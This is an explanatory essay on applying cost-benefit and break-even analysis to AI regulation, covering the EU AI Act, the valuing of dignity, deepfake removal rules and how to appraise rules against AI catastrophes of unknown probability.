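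### Europe's impact assessment and the delay

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also estimated the costs in euros and described the gains for fundamental rights in words. Compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The unpriced gains did affect this decision. The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, over a voluntary labelling scheme.

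In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those requirements, until December 2027 at the latest for such uses. Instead of a full impact assessment, it published a staff working document that estimated companies' savings. A delay would also allow wrongful decisions that the requirements would have prevented. An appraiser can therefore reverse the break-even calculation, dividing the savings by the number of those decisions to find how much companies save for each one.

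### The case against pricing

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling described a problem like California's in *Pricing the Priceless* (2002). They argued that benefits without a dollar value tend to drop out of the decision once an analysis produces a total in dollars. They also objected to pricing itself, because the usual methods ignore who bears a harm and whether that person had any choice. They thought translating health and nature into dollars was a poor way to decide how much to protect them, though they did not call for unlimited spending on either.

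In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people properly value different things in different ways. They use and trade commodities, but they owe persons respect, which is not something to be bought. What people would pay as consumers may also differ from what they think is right as citizens. A job applicant might pay $50 to avoid an interview that uses AI to read emotions. That amount depends on how much the applicant dislikes the interview and how much they can afford, but it doesn't show whether an employer should be allowed to impose it.

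Other critics hold that rights limit the trade-offs anyone may make. Steven Kelman, a political scientist, argued that some acts are morally right even when their costs exceed their benefits. On that view, a landlord whose software turns away Black tenants wrongs them even if the software saves more money than they lose. DeLong replied in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the method does not commit anyone to a crude utilitarianism. He argued that it is a practical way to promote whatever values people hold.

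Kelman and DeLong can both be right because they describe different decisions. A right can establish that no landlord may discriminate, but not whether inspectors should audit 100 landlords or 10,000, because the money for audits could also protect other people's rights. An appraiser should therefore first remove the options that violate rights, then use break-even analysis only on those that remain.

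In *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue that if people lose welfare when others are wronged, agencies should count that loss, measured by willingness to pay, unless the law forbids it. They concede that preventing such losses is not the main reason to protect moral values. This is a serious limitation for rules on discrimination, because the method measures onlookers' distress, and a wrong to an unpopular group may distress very few of them.

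### Does a finite budget put a price on dignity?

Sunstein replies to the critics that officials cannot avoid putting some value on dignity. Suppose they adopt the hypothetical rule, which costs $2,000 for each wrongful decision prevented, but reject a stricter rule that would cost $20,000 for each additional wrongful decision prevented. In his view, they have implicitly valued preventing a wrongful decision at between $2,000 and $20,000.

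A finite budget for protecting dignity shows that people limit what they will give up for it, but not that they would trade it for money. A state that pays for 50 public defenders and not 51 may have run out of money or doubted that one more lawyer would help, without deciding what a wrongful conviction is worth. Prices also normally permit exchange. If $2,000 were the price of a wrongful refusal, a bank could pay each victim $2,000 and keep its faulty software, and few supporters of the rule would accept that.

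Part of Sunstein's argument still holds, because the money has other uses. If a government spends $20,000 to prevent a wrongful refusal in hiring but will not spend $500 to prevent one in housing, it should explain why. An appraiser can compare these figures as costs per wrongful decision prevented, without treating them as the value of a person's dignity.

The legal scholar Rachel Bayefsky also wants agencies to include dignity in their analyses without putting a price on it. In her 2014 article, she acknowledges that pricing would stop an agency from justifying a costly rule by a vague appeal to dignity (Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*). She proposes instead that agencies describe precisely what is at stake.

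A precise description of a harm shows critics who suffers and how, but not when protection costs too much, so it works best alongside a break-even figure. California's assessment had neither. Its account of the automated-decision benefits ranges from staff turnover to software for jail-or-release decisions, but includes little about how an unexplained refusal affects an applicant.

### When values conflict

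Protecting one person's dignity can harm another's or restrict a freedom. In *Virtue Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein, Jason Marisam (2014) asks whether values such as dignity may count as costs, what agencies should do when such values conflict, and which values they may consider.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people), within 48 hours of a complaint. Websites in a hurry will also remove some lawful posts, such as satire or consensual adult images. In a hypothetical year, websites receive 100,000 complaints and remove every reported post, including 10,000 that were lawful.

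Marisam quotes Bayefsky's finding that agencies had only treated dignity as a benefit. He takes no side on whether that should change, but warns that conservatives may distrust a method in which dignity can only help the case for regulation. In the deepfake case, there is no good reason to leave out the dignity cost, since the people who made the 10,000 lawful posts lose some freedom of expression and a website may have publicly treated them as sexual abusers.

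When values conflict, agencies could assess both sides, as they do when a rule reduces one risk but increases another. Marisam fears that this would let officials adjust two vague quantities to reach any result they wanted. He also considers presuming instead that the values cancel out. Here, that would treat online sexual deepfakes of 90,000 people as equal to 10,000 wrongful removals.

Break-even analysis can help without putting a price on either harm. Leaving compliance costs aside, the rule does more good than harm unless a wrongful removal is more than nine times as bad as leaving a sexual deepfake online. The same method can compare versions of the rule. Suppose letting posters respond before removal would save 8,000 lawful posts but keep each deepfake up for an extra day. Victims would endure a total of about 11 more days of exposure for each lawful post saved. Readers who think that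 is too much added exposure might prefer to remove images first and restore the lawful ones on appeal.

Marisam suggests that OIRA could publish a list of the values that count, or let agencies experiment and accept or reject their choices case by case. He warns that without some limit, one administration could invoke "magnanimity" to support a rule and the next could invoke "temperance" to block it. For deepfakes, existing law already determines much of which values count. Executive Order 13563 lists human dignity but not free expression, yet the First Amendment protects expression regardless of what OIRA decides. A court could strike down the rule for removing too much lawful speech, even if everyone at the agency considered a nine-to-one ratio acceptable.

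## Appraising AI catastrophes of unknown probability

Suppose a government wants to require developers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to guard them against theft. An audit can measure how often hiring software makes mistakes, but not how often these models will cause a disaster that has never happened. An appraiser can still calculate how far the rule would have to lower the odds of disaster to justify its cost.

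### The break-even probability

The calculation needs only the rule's yearly cost and the loss that the catastrophe would cause:

**Cut in yearly probability needed = yearly cost of the rule ÷ loss from the catastrophe**

A catastrophe that killed one million people would cause a loss of $10 trillion, valuing each death at $10 million, a rounded value of a statistical life. A rule that costs $1 billion a year would break even if it cut the yearly probability of that catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000.

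Whether a rule could plausibly do that depends on the starting risk. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the rule has to remove a hundredth of it. If the risk is one in a million, removing all of it would be worth only $10 million a year, and no billion-dollar rule can pass. The table gives the share of the starting risk that rules of different cost would have to remove:

| Starting risk per year | $1 billion rule | $10 billion rule | $100 billion rule |
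|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 100% | Cannot pass |
| 0.01% | 100% | Cannot pass | Cannot pass |
| One in a million | Cannot pass | Cannot pass | Cannot pass |

The rule's cost and the probability of catastrophe must cover the same period. Experts often give odds for a decade or a century, and a 1 percent risk over ten years is about 0.1 percent a year. An appraiser who enters the 1 percent as a yearly figure makes the rule look about ten times as valuable as it is.

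The calculation should also include smaller accidents, whose costs are easier to estimate. In October 2025 RAND, a US research institute, published a cost-benefit study of AI disasters by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. RAND says they asked what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) reports that they built scenarios by analogy with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with losses from millions of dollars to billions or more. Jackson expects such accidents to become a normal feature of complex systems that contain AI. If the billion-dollar rule also prevented one $1 billion accident every two years, it would save $500 million a year, and the cut in catastrophic risk needed to justify its cost would fall to 1 in 20,000.

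### Asking experts for the odds

Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, appraisers usually turn to expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgements. In one survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks and could revise their ratings after seeing the group's.

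How an analyst combines the experts' answers can decide the result. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk at 1 percent and another at one in a million. Their ordinary average is about 0.5 percent, so the billion-dollar rule has to remove 2 percent of the risk to break even. Their geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for very small probabilities, is 0.01 percent, so the rule has to remove all of the risk. An agency should publish the separate answers and show the result under both methods.

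Break-even analysis also requires an estimate of how much a particular rule would change the odds of catastrophe, which surveys about AI risk rarely collect. Someone can therefore believe that the risk is high and still expect a particular rule to fail the test. Some measures are likely to change the odds more than others. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests that decision-makers focus on the more promising kinds of measures that do not need the federal government.

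A rule's effect may also fade. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) uses an economic model to show that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, copying it gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve, so more people can acquire it. Suppose the billion-dollar rule cuts the risk by 2 in 10,000 in its first year, and the cut then halves every year. Over four years, the rule costs $4 billion and delivers $3.75 billion in benefits, so it fails the cost-benefit test even though it passes in the first year.

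### Catastrophes nobody has imagined

Sunstein thought that officials can usually at least name the possible outcomes. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think that officials cannot do this for the most advanced AI. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who relies on past events misses the second and third groups, and a survey about a fixed list of risks misses the third.

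One proposed remedy pairs people who write scenarios with insurance underwriters. Working independently, the writers would describe a catastrophe in detail and the underwriters would estimate its probability and cost. An agency would then combine and publish the estimates before the next round. In the proposal's mathematical model, repeated rounds give better risk estimates than observed history alone, under certain assumptions.

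The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if terrorists used a car bomb to spread radioactive caesium across Atlanta, which has never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that it do the same for the most severe AI risks. But in the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly had to estimate losses, which they can do from property values and payrolls. They have no comparable records for judging the odds of an AI catastrophe.

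Scenarios are still useful for estimating the loss in the formula. In one scenario, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and contaminates New York subway cars that 5,000 people then ride in. If all of them died, the loss would be $50 billion, and a rule costing $1 billion a year would have to prevent one such attack every 50 years to break even. If a rule guards against many kinds of attack, analysts can add up the benefits, as long as the scenarios do not overlap. Each added detail, however, makes a scenario more vivid but less probable.

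### Jones's estimate of what to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to work out a budget for reducing the risk. He starts from the same $10 million value, which makes avoiding a 1 percent chance of death worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up about 4 percent of GDP.

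In the main case, Jones assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent, about ten years away. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, without counting future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. Stanford GSB (2026) reported in January that Jones's modelling supported spending at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

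The March 2025 draft fails a break-even check on its own numbers. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The draft seems to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year's cost. With all ten years' costs counted, the model's optimal spending would be zero at a 1 percent risk and 15.8 percent of GDP at a 10 percent risk.

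Large spending may still be justified, because many of the surveyed researchers put the risk at 5 or 10 percent. But the argument then depends on accepting their estimates, whereas Jones had presented 1 percent as a cautious assumption that was high enough to justify it.

A simpler version avoids the model. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, so it breaks even if it removes about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk. Nobody has good evidence on whether safety spending would do that. Jones lets its effectiveness range from zero to almost complete. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a laboratory that moves computing power from customers to safety research. In the baseline, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger starts lower. Both reductions far exceed the standard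 of 1 in 10,000, but they follow from assumptions about how safety research reduces danger.

### The cost of slower progress

Compliance may be the smaller part of a rule's cost. If testing delays a medical advance that would save 10,000 lives a year, each year of delay costs $100 billion at the same $10 million a life. That would move a rule with $1 billion in compliance costs into the last column of the table, where it has to remove an entire 1 percent risk to justify its cost. The agency can observe neither the delayed advance nor the catastrophe, so it needs a range of estimates for each.

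In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compares a future in which AI assists people with one in which it works autonomously. Forgoing autonomous AI until 2045 would break even only if benefits outside the model, such as safety, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. For a $31 trillion economy, about the size of the US economy, that is $37 trillion to $87 trillion. Preventing the hypothetical $10 trillion catastrophe would not be enough, even if it were otherwise certain to happen. If the catastrophe instead killed all 340 million Americans, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion, and the policy would have to lower its probability over the whole period by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points to break even.

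John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, uses costs like these to argue against regulating AI on the grounds of existential risk. McGinnis considers the danger speculative and the losses from regulation much more certain. A country that held back could fall behind its military rivals, and everyone would lose the help AI might give against other catastrophes. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), McGinnis argued that governments could not enforce a worldwide ban and should support research on safe AI instead.

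This is a strong case against a ban but a weaker one against a rule on testing or security, which might delay a model by weeks. Even the cost of a slowdown is disputed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that slowing the most advanced AI might cost the United States little, because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, not a few months' lead in research. McGinnis's alternative must also pass the break-even test. Public funding for safety research is worthwhile only if there is a risk that the research can reduce, so its supporters cannot treat that risk as zero.

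### Extreme losses

Farber has long worried that regulators neglect extreme risks because they concentrate on outcomes whose odds they can estimate. An analyst who uses only the most likely loss in a break-even analysis can make the same mistake. Suppose a catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of costing $100 billion, a 9 percent chance of costing $1 trillion and a 1 percent chance of costing $100 trillion. If the analyst uses the most likely loss, a billion-dollar rule has to cut the yearly probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100 to break even. The average loss is $1.18 trillion, mostly because of the worst case, and using it lowers the required cut to 1 in 1,180.

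The opposite worry is that a large enough loss can justify any rule. If each of the world's 8 billion people is valued at $10 million, human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a rule that costs $1 billion would break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 80 million. Counting future generations makes the required reduction even smaller. Nobody can tell whether a rule lowers the probability by that much, or raises it just as much because developers move to a country with weaker rules.

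The value of a statistical life is a price for small risks, and it becomes unreliable when multiplied up to the death of everyone, since people cannot pay more than they have. An appraiser can check whether the rule still passes with a much lower estimate of the loss. More importantly, supporters should have to explain how the rule would prevent the catastrophe and give evidence for each step. For a security rule, they might show that thieves have tried to steal models and that the required defences stop most attempts in tests. This would give some reason to think that the rule lowers the odds of catastrophe, though it would not establish what those odds are. Supporters should also compare the rule with other ways to reduce the same danger, because the huge loss is a reason to fund any of them and does not help in choosing between them.

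### Maximin and weighted worst cases

Some decision methods, such as maximin, do not require probabilities. A regulator using maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If a regulation costing $1 billion would certainly prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe, the worst outcome is a loss of $1 billion with the regulation and $10 trillion without it, so the regulator would adopt it.

Maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome, gives perverse results for most safety rules because they would only make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a $1 billion rule halves a 1 percent yearly risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The reduction is worth $50 billion a year, but a regulator using maximin would reject the rule because the worst outcome would be the catastrophe plus the cost of the rule. The same regulator would accept a $5 trillion ban that excluded a $10 trillion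 catastrophe with odds of one in a billion.

Sunstein examined the idea more closely in *Maximin* (2020). He thinks it is generally a very bad guide for regulators because following it would usually make people worse off. He sees a case for it when the worst outcomes are terrible and officials cannot assign probabilities, or when extreme outcomes are more likely than the usual models imply. Even then, he hesitates if avoiding the danger would be very costly or would sacrifice very large gains. He calls these possible gains "miracles" and treats them as the counterpart to worst cases. AI may well make both possible, since a model that could help design a virus might also help stop a pandemic.

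Farber has explored a compromise that gives weight to both the best and the worst case. Officials would adopt the rule in the example that certainly prevents the catastrophe if they gave the worst case a weight above 1 in 10,000. This number equals the break-even probability, but here it shows how cautious the officials are, and the method gives them no way to tell whether it is too much. Like maximin, the method also rejects any rule that only makes the catastrophe less likely, because such a rule leaves both the best and the worst case possible and adds its cost to each.

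These methods are most useful when officials have a cheap option that rules out the worst outcome, such as requiring a developer to be able to shut down a model within minutes. When every option leaves some chance of catastrophe, the appraiser has to go back to estimating rough probabilities and how much each option changes them.

### Could cost-benefit analysis block a federal rule?

Courts have not required agencies to put a number on every benefit. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule that required some investment funds to register and report data. The Commission had not estimated how much the data would help prevent a financial crisis, and the court held that the law does not require agencies to "measure the immeasurable". A similar argument could support a rule requiring AI developers to report dangerous incidents.

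Courts are less forgiving when an agency does not explain itself. In 2011 the same court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholder nominations of directors, partly because the Commission had neither estimated certain costs nor explained why it could not. In 2008 another appeals court rejected fuel-economy standards because the road-safety agency had given no value to cutting carbon emissions. The agency cited the wide range of estimates, but the court said the value was "certainly not zero".

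An agency that regulates the most advanced AI should therefore expect challenges from developers if it ignores the cost of slower progress, and from safety groups if it weakens a rule by treating catastrophe as impossible. Publishing a break-even calculation would help the agency answer both, if it justified its assumptions about the starting risk and the rule's effect. The agency would also need clear authority from Congress. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, so a lack of authority may now be a greater danger to an AI rule than a missing figure in its cost-benefit analysis.

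The White House could stop the rule before it reached a court. OIRA can return a rule whose analysis it finds inadequate, or press the agency to choose a cheaper version. Unless an exemption applies, the rule would also have to meet the offset and cap requirements of Executive Order 14192. Lowering the odds of a $10 trillion catastrophe would not count toward either requirement.
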